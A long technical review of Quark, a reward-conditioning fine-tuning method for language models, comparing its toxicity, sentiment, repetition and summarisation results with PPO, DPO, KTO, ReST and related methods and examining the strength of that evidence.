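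Ranking responses to all prompts together makes sense when a score means the same thing for every prompt. A toxicity score of 0.4 is bad whatever the prompt, but ranking within each prompt would give the top label, r_K, to the least toxic of several toxic responses. Quark's ranking holds r_K to the same standard across prompts. It also works with Quark's initial pool, which has only one response per prompt, too few to rank within each prompt.

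The argument fails for reward models trained on human comparisons, because the zero point of their scores is arbitrary for each prompt. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt could move all of that prompt's responses into Quark's top group. Three years later, QRPO instead ranks each response against others to the same prompt.

### What is left of reinforcement learning

Unlike PPO, Quark has no value model. Instead, it controls the variance of the reward by sorting samples into quantile groups. A sample's score only determines which of K tokens it gets, so a single extreme score cannot produce an extreme update. Lu and colleagues note that the extra models in methods like PPO often double the number of trainable parameters. Quark still has to run the frozen reference model during training to compute the KL term.

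Quark also doesn't use clipping. PPO needs clipping to limit its updates, which assume that the samples come from a policy close to the current one. Quark's likelihood term doesn't assume this. A response from ten rounds ago is still a correct example of its group if the group is up to date, and Quark re-sorts the pool every round to keep the groups current. Quark also keeps β fixed instead of using an adaptive KL schedule, which changes β during training to hold the policy at a chosen distance from the reference model.

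Quark still uses a reward function, a penalty for leaving the reference model, and repeated sampling from the policy as it trains. The loss by itself is supervised learning and doesn't contain the expected reward or its gradient, but Lu and colleagues classify Quark as "online, off-policy" reinforcement learning. It is online because the current policy keeps generating new responses, which the reward function scores, and off-policy because each batch also contains responses from the reference model and earlier versions of the policy.

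Quark treats the task as a one-step bandit, a reinforcement learning setting in which an agent takes one action, here writing a whole response, then receives one reward and starts again. Unlike the Decision Transformer, which learned from a fixed set of attempts, Quark's policy changes its own training data, and the responses it writes after r_K determine the next quantile boundaries. The case for calling Quark reinforcement learning depends on this loop, because without steps 4 and 5 it would be reward-conditioned supervised learning with a KL penalty.

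## Quark tested against PPO, 2022

Lu and colleagues tested Quark on toxic language, unwanted sentiment and repetition, and compared it with PPO on the first two. The results come from GPT-2, a model from an earlier generation than today's assistants. It only continues text and has no training in following instructions.

### Toxicity

RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of 100,000 text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations from language models. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on 85,000 of them and tested it on 10,000 non-toxic prompts. The reward came from Perspective API, a Google service that rates how rude, disrespectful or unreasonable a comment is. Quark used five quantile groups and a KL coefficient of 0.05.

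Each model generated 25 continuations of every test prompt, and Perspective API scored them for toxicity. *Maximum toxicity* is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. *Toxic probability* is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation of the 25. The team measured fluency by *perplexity*, roughly the inverse of the typical probability that a larger model, GPT2-XL, gives each token. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. They measured diversity by dist-2 and dist-3, the number of different two-token and three-token sequences divided by the length of the text. The team repeated the test on WritingPrompts, a set of story openings not used in training.

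Lu and colleagues ran PPO themselves and took the other baselines from *DExperts* (2021). The method in that paper steers GPT-2 during generation, using one model trained on toxic text and another on non-toxic text.

| Model | RealToxicityPrompts: maximum toxicity | Toxic probability | Perplexity | WritingPrompts: maximum toxicity | Toxic probability | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
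| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 | 0.572 | 0.610 | 12.99 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.343 | 0.156 | 42.53 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 | 0.234 | 0.048 | 15.49 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 | 0.193 | 0.018 | 14.49 |

Quark beat PPO on every measure except dist-2 diversity on RealToxicityPrompts, where both scored 0.80 against 0.85 for GPT-2. The two methods' results were much closer to each other than to GPT-2's. On RealToxicityPrompts, PPO lowered maximum toxicity by 0.309 and Quark by 0.331. The clearest difference was in toxic probability on WritingPrompts, where Quark wrote something toxic for 1.8 per cent of prompts and PPO for 4.8 per cent.

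Crowdworkers also compared Quark's continuations with those from each of the other models, with three people judging each pair. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won, and in the rest neither won.

| Question | RealToxicityPrompts: Quark | PPO | WritingPrompts: Quark | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less toxic | 12 | 12 | 15 | 8 |
| More topical | 22 | 14 | 32 | 17 |
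| More fluent | 28 | 18 | 32 | 20 |

Lu and colleagues write that raters found Quark less toxic than all the baselines on both sets of prompts, but their figures for RealToxicityPrompts show a tie with PPO, at 12 per cent each. They show the same tie with DAPT, which is GPT-2 after further training on non-toxic text, although DAPT's maximum toxicity of 0.428 is more than twice Quark's. The two measures differ because maximum toxicity records the worst of 25 continuations, while raters compared single continuations from each model. Even GPT-2 wrote nothing toxic in 25 attempts on almost half the prompts, so most of the pairs that raters saw differed little in toxicity.

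Quark's lead on WritingPrompts is also uncertain. With about 200 comparisons for each pair of models, 15 against 8 per cent is at most about 30 wins against 16. If each comparison counts once, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twenty.

Quark ranks the responses to all prompts together, so it may rarely train on its top token followed by a hostile prompt. The test used non-toxic prompts, so it could not measure how much this weakness matters.

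### Sentiment

In the second task, GPT-2 Large had to write positive continuations of negative prompts, and a separately trained version had to do the reverse. Lu and colleagues again trained on 85,000 prompts, this time from a collection of web text. They tested on 2,500 negative, 2,500 positive and 5,000 neutral prompts. A small sentiment classifier provided the scores used both as the reward and to measure the results. The settings were the same as in the toxicity task.

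| Model | Goal positive: % positive on negative prompts | On neutral prompts | Perplexity | Goal negative: % positive on positive prompts | On neutral prompts | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.00 | 50.02 | 11.42 | 99.08 | 50.02 | 11.42 |
| DExperts | 36.42 | 94.46 | 25.83 | 35.99 | 3.77 | 45.91 |
| PPO | 43.13 | 94.10 | 15.16 | 32.22 | 3.65 | 15.54 |
| Quark | 46.55 | 95.00 | 14.54 | 27.50 | 2.75 | 14.72 |

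Quark again has a small lead in every column. Neither method could reliably reverse the sentiment of a text, and more than half of Quark's continuations of negative prompts were still negative. Ranking across prompts could hurt Quark most in this test. But PPO, which does not sort responses into groups, did slightly worse on the same prompts, so the difficulty probably lies mainly in the prompts.

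Human raters preferred Quark to PPO on every question. When the goal was positive text, they judged Quark's continuation more positive in 16 per cent of comparisons and PPO's in 6 per cent. Quark also led by 32 to 26 per cent on topicality and 33 to 28 on fluency. When the goal was negative text, Quark led by 37 to 21 per cent on sentiment, 29 to 18 on topicality and 31 to 20 on fluency. These ratings are better evidence for Quark than the toxicity ratings, because here the raters agreed with the classifier on sentiment, the property that training was meant to change.

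### Repetition

GPT-2 tends to repeat itself under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. In one example from the paper, a model fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles writes that the same officer was promoted to lieutenant colonel year after year. To reduce this repetition, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, then applied Quark with eight groups and a KL coefficient of 0.01. The reward was the product of the shares of two-token, three-token and four-token sequences in the response that were unique. A response with shares of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98 would score 0.84.

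This experiment compared Quark with *unlikelihood training* and did not include PPO. For each token the model should avoid, such as a word already in the text, unlikelihood training adds −log(1 − p) to the loss, where p is the token's probability. This term grows with p, so training pushes p down.

| Training | Repeated two-token sequences, % | Diversity reward | Human rating: fluency | Coherence | Overall |
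| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.21 | 0.04 | 1.89 | 2.55 | 1.96 |
| Quark | 39.89 | 0.35 | 2.75 | 3.20 | 2.77 |
| Unlikelihood | 24.12 | 0.61 | 2.90 | 3.19 | 3.00 |
| Quark and unlikelihood | 18.76 | 0.67 | 3.92 | 4.04 | 3.87 |

Unlikelihood training alone reduced repetition more than Quark alone, even though Quark directly optimised the diversity reward. Lu and colleagues found this unsurprising because the unlikelihood loss acts on the individual tokens that cause the repetition. Quark's single score for the whole text is a weaker signal when a loss can target the bad tokens.

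Quark combined with unlikelihood training did best, with an overall rating of 3.87 out of 5, close to the 4.07 that raters gave the original Wikipedia continuations. Raters agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42 for the overall score, where 1 is perfect agreement. Still, the combination's gain of 0.87 points over unlikelihood training alone is large.

### Removing parts of Quark

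Lu and colleagues also changed one part of Quark at a time on the toxicity task and measured the effect on a separate set of validation prompts.

| Version | Maximum toxicity | Perplexity | dist-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full Quark, exact KL | 0.194 | 12.72 | 0.83 |
| No KL term | 0.192 | 13.29 | 0.83 |
| Approximate KL | 0.194 | 13.86 | 0.84 |
| New samples drawn with random reward tokens | 0.286 | 12.40 | 0.84 |
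| New samples drawn from the reference model | 0.291 | 12.53 | 0.80 |
| Training on the top group only | 0.115 | 21.92 | 0.66 |
| Top group only, no reward tokens | 0.263 | 14.19 | 0.77 |

Removing the KL penalty hardly changed toxicity or diversity and raised perplexity by 0.57. One would expect such a small effect at β = 0.05, where the reference model has only about 5 per cent of the weight in the ideal policy. In separate runs, Lu and colleagues raised β and found that perplexity fell while toxicity rose slightly, so the term works in the intended direction.

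The approximate version looks worse than no penalty at all. It replaces the sum over the vocabulary with the log-ratio for the one token in the sample, and Lu and colleagues suggest that noise in this estimate is to blame. Their printed formula suggests another explanation. Subtracting β log( π_ref(y)/π(y) ) from the likelihood term gives

log π(y) − β log( π_ref(y)/π(y) ) = (1 + β) log π(y) − β log π_ref(y)

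The last term does not depend on the policy, so the reference model has no influence on training. The rest is the ordinary likelihood multiplied by 1.05, and Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, largely cancels a constant factor like that. If the team put the approximation into the loss as printed, the runs labelled "no KL" and "approximate KL" were trained in almost the same way, yet their perplexities differ by 0.57. The exact penalty's advantage over no penalty is also 0.57, so that advantage could also be chance. This reasoning would not apply if the team subtracted the approximation from the reward, as PPO does.

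Training on only the top group gave the lowest toxicity of any version, but perplexity rose from 12.72 to 21.92 and dist-2 fell from 0.79 to 0.43, even with the KL penalty still in place. In these runs, training on every group protected fluency and diversity far more than the KL penalty did.

Lu and colleagues suspect overfitting, and a rough count supports them. The first 500 updates draw 64,000 samples, most of which can be different when they come from the full first pool of 85,000 responses. If training used only the top fifth, which holds 17,000 responses, each would come up almost four times. Training on the lower groups also keeps the model practised in writing ordinary text, some of which comes from the reference model.

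Two things limit this conclusion. First, the versions did not reach the same toxicity, so some of the lost fluency may result from reducing toxicity further, and a larger β might have prevented part of the loss. Second, the last row of the table is hard to explain. If all training samples carry the same top token, the token contains no information, and leaving it out should make little difference. Yet the version without tokens had more than twice the toxicity and much lower perplexity. Lu and colleagues do not explain the gap, which may reflect an undescribed difference in the set-up or large variation between runs.

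**Exploration.** When the frozen reference model supplied all the new samples, maximum toxicity on the validation prompts was 0.291. GPT-2 scored 0.527 on the test prompts, so if the two sets of prompts are similar, about 70 per cent of Quark's improvement came without any samples from the policy. Sampling from the policy with a random reward token lowered toxicity only slightly more, to 0.286. The rest of the gain came from sampling with the top group's token and adding those responses to the pool. With the number of updates fixed, more frequent exploration lowered toxicity further and increased diversity, while perplexity first fell and then rose.

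Increasing the number of groups lowered toxicity and slightly raised perplexity, as the theory of conditioning on a quantile predicts. Toxicity fell over training for every reward token, including the lowest, as better samples raised all the group boundaries.

### How strong the case against PPO is

Lu and colleagues searched over the number of groups, the KL coefficient and the frequency of exploration to find good settings for Quark. Their appendix lists those settings but gives none for PPO and describes no similar search. PPO is sensitive to such choices. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) varied PPO's target KL and its discount factor, which, when set below 1, reduces a token's credit for later rewards. On a sentiment task, PPO raised its score by exploiting the reward when the factor was 1, and a factor of 0.95 worked better. A better-tuned PPO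 might therefore have closed gaps as small as 0.022 in maximum toxicity. Lu and colleagues also write that Quark trained faster than PPO, but they report GPU hours only for Quark, about 100 for each of the first two tasks.

The Quark researchers did not repeat the runs with enough random seeds to calculate confidence intervals, citing limited computing resources. It is therefore unclear whether another pair of runs would have put PPO ahead. Quark led consistently across two tasks and several test sets, which is some evidence that the lead was not due to chance, although some of those results come from the same trained model.

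Perspective API supplied both the reward and the evaluation scores, so a policy that learned to exploit its errors would have scored well. Human ratings are the only check on this in the toxicity task, and they were tied on RealToxicityPrompts. The API also changes over time. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored old model outputs with a newer version and found that the ranking of models on a public benchmark changed. GPT-2's score of 0.527 had already appeared in *DExperts* in 2021, while Lu and colleagues queried the API between January and May 2022, so their comparisons with the older methods mix API versions. The comparison between PPO and Quark avoids most of this problem because both used the API in the same period.

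### Later comparisons

The closest thing to a replication comes from a separate team, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*. They implemented both PPO and Quark as baselines for their own method, TOLE, so they had no obvious stake in which of the two did better. On RealToxicityPrompts, Quark's maximum toxicity was 0.237 and PPO's was 0.288, a wider gap than in the original paper. Quark also had lower perplexity, 17.23 against 18.22. Li and colleagues trained their own classifier on about 1.5 million comments to provide the reward, and kept Perspective API for evaluation. If they also used this reward for the baselines, Quark's lead does not depend on using the same scorer for training and evaluation. They report no repeated runs either.

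Their sentiment results are weaker evidence because PPO's scores for the positive goal, 43.13 and 94.10 per cent, match those of Lu and colleagues to the second decimal. This suggests that the scores were copied rather than measured in a new run.

TOLE scores each token by how much it changes the classifier's estimate, and it reached a lower maximum toxicity, 0.206, than either baseline. As with unlikelihood training, feedback on individual tokens worked better than one score per text. TOLE also uses quantiles, though not as labels. It divides the rewards into intervals and adds random noise to each reward while keeping it within its interval, which preserves the order between intervals but not the exact scores. When Li and colleagues trained on the classifier's raw scores instead, both accuracy and diversity fell. This fits the idea that discarding fine differences makes a classifier harder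 to exploit, though the comparison removed the intervals and the noise together. Varying the number of intervals from three to nine had little effect on the final result. The number of groups matters more in Quark because it also determines how selective the top group is.

In a test by Quark's lead author, PPO reduced toxicity more than Quark did. Lu, Brahman and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)*, left GPT-2 Large frozen and trained a second model to adjust its next-token probabilities. Maximum toxicity was 0.125 with PPO as the training algorithm and 0.138 with Quark. Quark had slightly lower perplexity (11.94 against 12.47), and diversity was the same. Quark therefore had lower perplexity than PPO in all three studies, but its advantage in reducing toxicity did not hold in this set-up.

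*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) includes both PPO and Quark in a results table but reuses their original scores, so the table is not new evidence about how they compare. The reason given is that training against a newer Perspective API would have produced different models.

None of these comparisons used a reward learned from human preferences, which Lu and colleagues left for future work. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that simulates human feedback, adapted Quark to instruction following with three changes. It replaced the old samples with each new batch, because re-sorting a growing pool took more and more time. It trained only on the top reward group, because training on several groups raised the reward less efficiently. It also dropped an entropy penalty, a term that acts on the randomness of the policy's output, because the penalty brought no benefit. In the toxicity ablation, training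 on the top group alone had also given the highest reward, but it greatly reduced fluency and diversity. The old samples and lower groups had helped keep the policy near its starting point. Without them, *AlpacaFarm* relied on a KL penalty to do this, with the same coefficient as before, 0.05.

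## Conditioning and filtering on preference data, beside PPO and DPO, 2023 to 2025

People usually judge language models by comparing two responses, but reward conditioning needs a label for each response. Researchers can either label the preferred response "good" and the rejected one "bad", or fit a reward model to the comparisons and sort responses by its score. DPO appeared a year after Quark as an alternative to conditioning. It is about as simple, trains on the pairs directly and needs no reward model.

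### Good and bad tokens from the start of training

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used conditioning to train GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) from random weights on 3.32 billion tokens. An automatic scorer rated each sentence of text or line of code. Segments that reached a threshold got a "good" token in front of them, and the rest got a "bad" token. At test time, the user starts the text with the good token. Labelling each segment worked substantially better than labelling whole documents.

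"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" uses automatic scores to stand in for human preferences. A classifier rated toxicity, a detector counted email addresses, names and other personal information, and a style checker counted breaches of Python's formatting guide. The paper compares conditional training with ordinary training and with four other methods that use the same scores. The first discards low-scoring documents, and the second applies unlikelihood training to low-scoring segments. The third, reward-weighted regression, multiplies each segment's log-likelihood by exp(R/β), where R is the segment's reward, so its ideal result is the KL-regularised optimum with the training text as the reference distribution. The fourth uses the advantage in the exponent instead of the reward.

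Ordinary training produced text with an average toxicity score of 0.0141, and conditional training reduced this to 0.0011. To check that the model had kept its general ability, the team measured its KL divergence from GPT-3, a much larger model. On the toxicity task, conditional training did better on both measures than every other method that used the scores. It was also the only method that no other method clearly beat on any of the three tasks, though filtering produced fewer formatting errors in code. The same scorers supplied the labels and measured the results, so these figures would not reveal an error in the toxicity classifier.

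Adding the labels only during fine-tuning worked much less well. The team took models with ordinary pretraining and fine-tuned them conditionally on 1.6 billion or 330 million tokens, about half or a tenth of the full run. Both versions were clearly more toxic than the model that had seen the labels from the start. Quark and its successors are fine-tuning methods, so they also have to work against behavior the model has already learned.

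### Filtering by a rising threshold

Gulcehre and colleagues introduced Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) in 2023. It drops the labels and keeps only good samples. A *Grow* step samples many responses from the current policy and scores them. Several *Improve* steps then fine-tune the policy on the responses above a reward threshold that rises with each step. The next Grow step samples from the improved policy. Gulcehre later co-wrote the QRPO paper.

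*Beyond Human Data* (2023) presents a simplified version, ReST-EM, and derives it from expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. The first step weights each sampled response by f(r), where f is a non-negative function that never falls as the reward r rises. The second fits the policy to the weighted sample. Filtering and the usual KL-regularised objective differ only in the choice of f. If f is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, the result is filtering, and a perfect fit gives the same distribution as conditioning on a top quantile group with that cut-off. If f is exp(r/β), a perfect fit gives the KL-regularised optimum.

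A threshold shared by all prompts has the same weakness as Quark's ranking across prompts. Suppose an easy prompt and a hard prompt each have 60 responses, with scores spread evenly from 0.4 to 1.0 for the easy prompt and from 0 to 0.6 for the hard one. A threshold of 0.5 keeps 50 responses to the easy prompt and 10 to the hard one. Raising it to 0.7 keeps 30 responses to the easy prompt and none to the hard one, so the policy stops learning from the hard prompt.

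According to *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024), an overview of language-model techniques, ReST substantially improves machine translation with less computation and is best suited to tasks with a good reward model. *ReST-RL* (2025) keeps the filtering but replaces imitation with online reinforcement learning. It uses the reward to select beginnings of responses, samples new continuations from them, and trains on those continuations. On several coding benchmarks, it did better than both plain GRPO and a version of ReST combined with DPO.

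### Token conditioning beside DPO and offline PPO

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of conditioning against DPO. They fine-tuned four Pythia models, with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, and three Llama models, with 7, 13 and 30 billion. The training data combined three public collections of human preferences: Anthropic HH, OpenAssistant and Stanford Human Preferences. Four existing methods used the same preference pairs.

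| Method | What it does with each pair |
| --- | --- |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Imitates the preferred response after a "good" token and the rejected one after a "bad" token |
| SLiC | Pushes the preferred response's log-probability above the rejected one's by a set margin, and also imitates the supervised data |
| DPO | Widens the gap between the two responses, measured relative to the reference model |
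| Offline PPO | Gives the two responses rewards of +1 and −1 and applies PPO's clipped loss |

The offline PPO here differs greatly from standard PPO. It never samples from the policy and has no reward model. It clips each token's probability ratio relative to the fixed reference model, allowing a range of 0.25 to 4, where PPO commonly allows 0.8 to 1.2.

GPT-4 compared a trained model's response with the dataset response that supervised fine-tuning would have used as its target, and picked the better one for helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. A win rate of 50 per cent therefore means that the model's responses are as good as the dataset's by this measure.

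DPO and offline PPO matched or beat conditional fine-tuning and SLiC at every size, but the gap was statistically significant only for models with 13 billion parameters or more. Only the 13- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models trained with DPO or offline PPO reached 50 per cent. Up to 7 billion parameters, no method improved much on supervised fine-tuning, so results from the small models could hardly show differences between the methods. Offline PPO did as well as DPO on every model except the largest.

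Ethayarajh and colleagues explain the pattern with prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In that theory, people value an outcome by comparing it with a reference point, and losses weigh more than equal gains. The DPO and PPO loss functions have a similar form. Each takes a reward based on log(π/π_ref), subtracts a reference point, and passes the difference through a curve that flattens for large gains. The researchers call such loss functions "human-aware". Conditional fine-tuning doesn't qualify because it has no such reference point, and SLiC doesn't qualify because of its imitation term. However, the experiment did not isolate this property, and the four methods differ in many other ways. The researchers also say that human-aware losses cannot be called categorically better.

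### Why one good token is a weak push

Bayes' rule suggests a more specific reason, which is that conditioning on "good" selects very weakly. Half of the responses in a set of pairs are preferred, so this conditioning, which is Quark with K = 2, can at most double a response's probability.

DPO can push much harder. Suppose that every comparison for one prompt is between responses A and B, and that 60 per cent of raters prefer A. After the good token, a perfectly fitted model writes A 60 per cent of the time, the same as the raters' split. For DPO, a derivation in the KTO paper gives the odds of A over B as

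π(A | x)/π(B | x) = ( p/(1 − p) )^(1/β) · π_ref(A | x)/π_ref(B | x)

where p is the share of raters who prefer A. If the reference model writes A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the value in these experiments, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The best DPO policy therefore writes A 98 per cent of the time. Conditioning gives the same answer as DPO with β = 1, and unlike DPO it has no coefficient that one could lower. A method that pushes harder also exaggerates more when the raters are wrong. Actual DPO runs stop before reaching the optimum, so 98 per cent shows the direction of training, not its usual outcome.

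The dataset also limited the possible win rate. Given the good token, a perfectly trained model would write like the dataset's preferred responses. The judge compared the model's output with responses from the same dataset, many of them preferred ones, so even this model would have won only a little more than 50 per cent of the time. Quark avoids this limit by repeatedly sampling new responses and raising the group boundaries. The KTO experiment used only two groups and a fixed dataset, so it is evidence against conditioning on a fixed set of pairs but only weak evidence about Quark.

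The learning rate may also have hurt conditioning. All the methods used DPO's default rate unless the paper states otherwise. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that final performance is more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting, and that the best rate for their own method is two to ten times DPO's. Conditional fine-tuning might also have needed a higher rate, because it has to teach the model two new tokens.

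### The same labels with a different loss

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), the method that the paper introduces, shows that good-or-bad labels are not the problem. Like conditional fine-tuning, it needs only a label for each response, with no pairing. It defines r = log( π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ) and minimises the average of

λ_D · [ 1 − σ( β(r − z₀) ) ] for a good response

λ_U · [ 1 − σ( β(z₀ − r) ) ] for a bad response

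The weights λ_D and λ_U are usually 1, and z₀ estimates the reverse KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. KTO raises the probability of good responses and lowers that of bad ones, relative to the reference model. The logistic function σ is nearly flat at both ends, so responses that the policy already handles well or gets badly wrong have little effect on training. KTO lowers a bad response's probability under the prompt that users will type, whereas conditional fine-tuning raises it, but after a different token from the one used for good responses.

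After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every model size. Without that step, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The team also trained the instruction-following model Zephyr-β-SFT for one pass over UltraFeedback, a set of responses scored by an AI judge.

| Training | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Reasoning (BBH) | Multilingual questions (TydiQA) | Win rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
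| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the starting model | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |

The last row is most relevant to methods that score each response individually. It beats DPO in every column, using half the data and no pairs.

GPT-4 is a rough judge for differences of this size. In a separate test on 214 conversations, human raters preferred KTO's response over the dataset's response 72.9 per cent of the time, and DPO's 62.1 per cent of the time. GPT-4's figures were 65.2 and 60.0 per cent, and it agreed with individual human judgements only about two times in three. KTO's developers, some of them at the company Contextual AI, ran these comparisons themselves. In *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO*, Ethayarajh announced the release of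 56 models from the project, covering seven sizes and eight methods, so outsiders can test them with other judges.

### Quark on a preference task

After 2022, Quark served mainly as an optimiser inside other systems. Inference-Time Policy Adapters, by Lu and colleagues, used it to train an adapter, a small model that adjusts the output of a larger frozen one. The two models can be combined simply by multiplying their next-token probabilities. If the adapter rates an insult fifty times less likely than a polite word, the odds of the insult against the polite word fall fifty-fold. This requires only the large model's output probabilities, so Quark can steer a model whose weights are secret if its owner reveals those probabilities.

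In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) used Quark to train a model to summarise Reddit posts, with a reward model trained on human comparisons. They started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-J fine-tuned on human-written summaries. In each round they sampled 96 summaries for each of 2,048 posts, sorted them by reward into five groups, and trained on two from each group.

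For summarization, they made two changes to Quark. They ranked each summary only against others of the same post, which they describe as crucial for training. This is consistent with the objection to ranking across prompts with a learned reward model. They also dropped the KL penalty because its coefficient β had little effect. They kept the penalty in their toxicity runs, which started from plain GPT-2, because a policy could otherwise reach low toxicity by writing gibberish.

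Their own method, ALT, replaces the five new reward tokens with ordinary words, from "Excellent" down to "Horrible".

| Model | Reward-model score | Perplexity | Average length | Win rate against PPO, judged by GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.89 | 1.96 | 31.3 | not tested |
| PPO | 3.38 | 2.29 | 67.5 | – |
| Quark | 3.52 | 1.82 | 49.4 | 0.36 |
| ALT | 3.58 | 2.20 | 46.1 | 0.50 |

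Quark got a higher reward than PPO and stayed closer to the starting model, but GPT-4 chose PPO's summaries nearly two times in three. GPT-4's known bias toward long answers cannot explain this by itself, because ALT's summaries were shorter than Quark's and still did as well as PPO's in GPT-4's comparisons. The reward model evidently did not capture something that affected GPT-4's choices. Quark's win rate was 0.40 on news articles, which none of the models had trained on.

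Abadal Lloret and colleagues also report that Quark and ALT beat PPO's reward with about a fifth as many training samples. They count each post as one sample; Quark and ALT used about 19,000 posts and PPO used 116,000. To beat PPO's reward, Quark had to generate and score 96 summaries per post, or about 1.8 million in total.

ALT's advantage over Quark suggests that the label's form matters. The word "Excellent" has a meaning before training starts, unlike a new token. Replacing new tokens with words also cut maximum toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 0.148 to 0.082, with both models scored by the version of Perspective API from the same period.

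A search found no comparison of Quark itself with DPO on a preference task. The closest result is a test of ALT on Anthropic's dialogue data, in which GPT-3.5 labelled the responses with phrases such as "Harmless and very helpful". After 20 rounds, the ALT model wrote fewer harmful responses than a publicly available DPO model and scored close to it overall. GPT-3.5 supplied both the training labels and the final scores, which favours ALT.

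### Conditioning inside DPO

DPO uses only the order of a pair, so it lowers the probability of a response that a judge scored 8 relative to one that scored 9, however good both are. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (2024) addresses this by adding the judge's scores to the preference pairs and conditioning the model on them.

The natural construction uses each pair twice. After a prompt that asks for a response of quality 9, the first response is the preferred one. After the same prompt with a request for quality 8, the second is preferred. The loss on each is ordinary DPO with the requested score g as part of the prompt:

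−log σ( β log( π(y_g | x, g)/π_ref(y_g | x, g) ) − β log( π(y_other | x, g)/π_ref(y_other | x, g) ) )

Here y_g is the response whose score matches the request. The good second response gains probability when the prompt requests its score and loses it when the prompt requests the better response's score, so the model learns both what an 8 looks like and that a 9 is better. At test time the user asks for the top score. Unlike in token conditioning, the model does not have to imitate either response, and β again controls how strongly training changes the model.

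On UltraFeedback data, models trained with conditioned DPO consistently beat those trained with plain DPO on three tests of instruction following: AlpacaEval 2.0, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard-Auto. Plain DPO sometimes made the starting model worse on Arena-Hard-Auto, which involves harder reasoning, but conditioned DPO did not. Average scores on academic benchmarks also rose for most model families. Conditioning therefore helped on preference data once training used a contrastive loss instead of imitation.

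### Which baseline is the strong one

Results comparing PPO with DPO differ, even on the same summarisation task. In *DPO Meets PPO* (2024), GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 59 per cent of the time, but PPO's training had probably gone wrong, because its summaries beat those from plain supervised fine-tuning only 41 per cent of the time. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), both methods improved on supervised fine-tuning and differed little from each other. Summaries from PPO with a KL penalty beat human-written ones 40.2 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent for DPO and 25.6 per cent for supervised fine-tuning.

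The starting model can matter more than the algorithm. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trained two model families on Anthropic's dialogue data, with DPO and with direct training on a reward, the broad approach that includes PPO. The table gives the percentage of non-tied comparisons each trained model won against its family's original instruction-following model.

| Training | Qwen | Gemma |
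| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 79.0 | 50.1 |
| DPO, no supervised stage | 46.9 | 47.1 |
| DPO after supervised fine-tuning | 82.0 | 54.2 |
| Direct reward, no supervised stage | 72.4 | 68.4 |
| Direct reward after supervised fine-tuning | 73.8 | 75.9 |

DPO does best on Qwen but is far behind on Gemma. Most of its success on Qwen came from the supervised stage, and without that stage it did worse than the original model. Beating DPO is therefore weak evidence for a new method if DPO skipped that stage, as is beating PPO if the PPO model does not outperform supervised fine-tuning. Quark's PPO baselines were sound by this standard, since PPO clearly improved on the starting model in both the toxicity and summarisation tests.

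Fresh samples may matter more than the choice between the two. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and measured its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o. Supervised fine-tuning reached 5.4 per cent, and DPO on a fixed dataset reached 7.1 per cent. Direct Nash Optimization, which trains in rounds, improved in every round and reached 18.4 per cent after the third.

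## Best-of-n distillation: quantiles as training weights, 2024

Best-of-n sampling can improve a language model's answers without training the model, by drawing n responses to a prompt and keeping the one a reward model scores highest, but every answer takes n times as much computation. In June and July 2024, three research groups published methods for *distilling* best-of-n into the policy, so that one sample from the trained policy resembles the best of n samples from the reference model. In best-of-n distillation, a response's quantile reward determines how much more or less likely the response should become, whereas Quark used ranks only to choose a label.

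### The best-of-n distribution

Let u be the quantile reward of a response y, and suppose that rewards are continuous, so that no two responses tie. If y is one of the n samples, it wins when the other n − 1 all score lower. Each of them does so with probability u, and all of them with probability u^(n−1). Since y could be any of the n draws,

π_BoN(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · n · u^(n−1)

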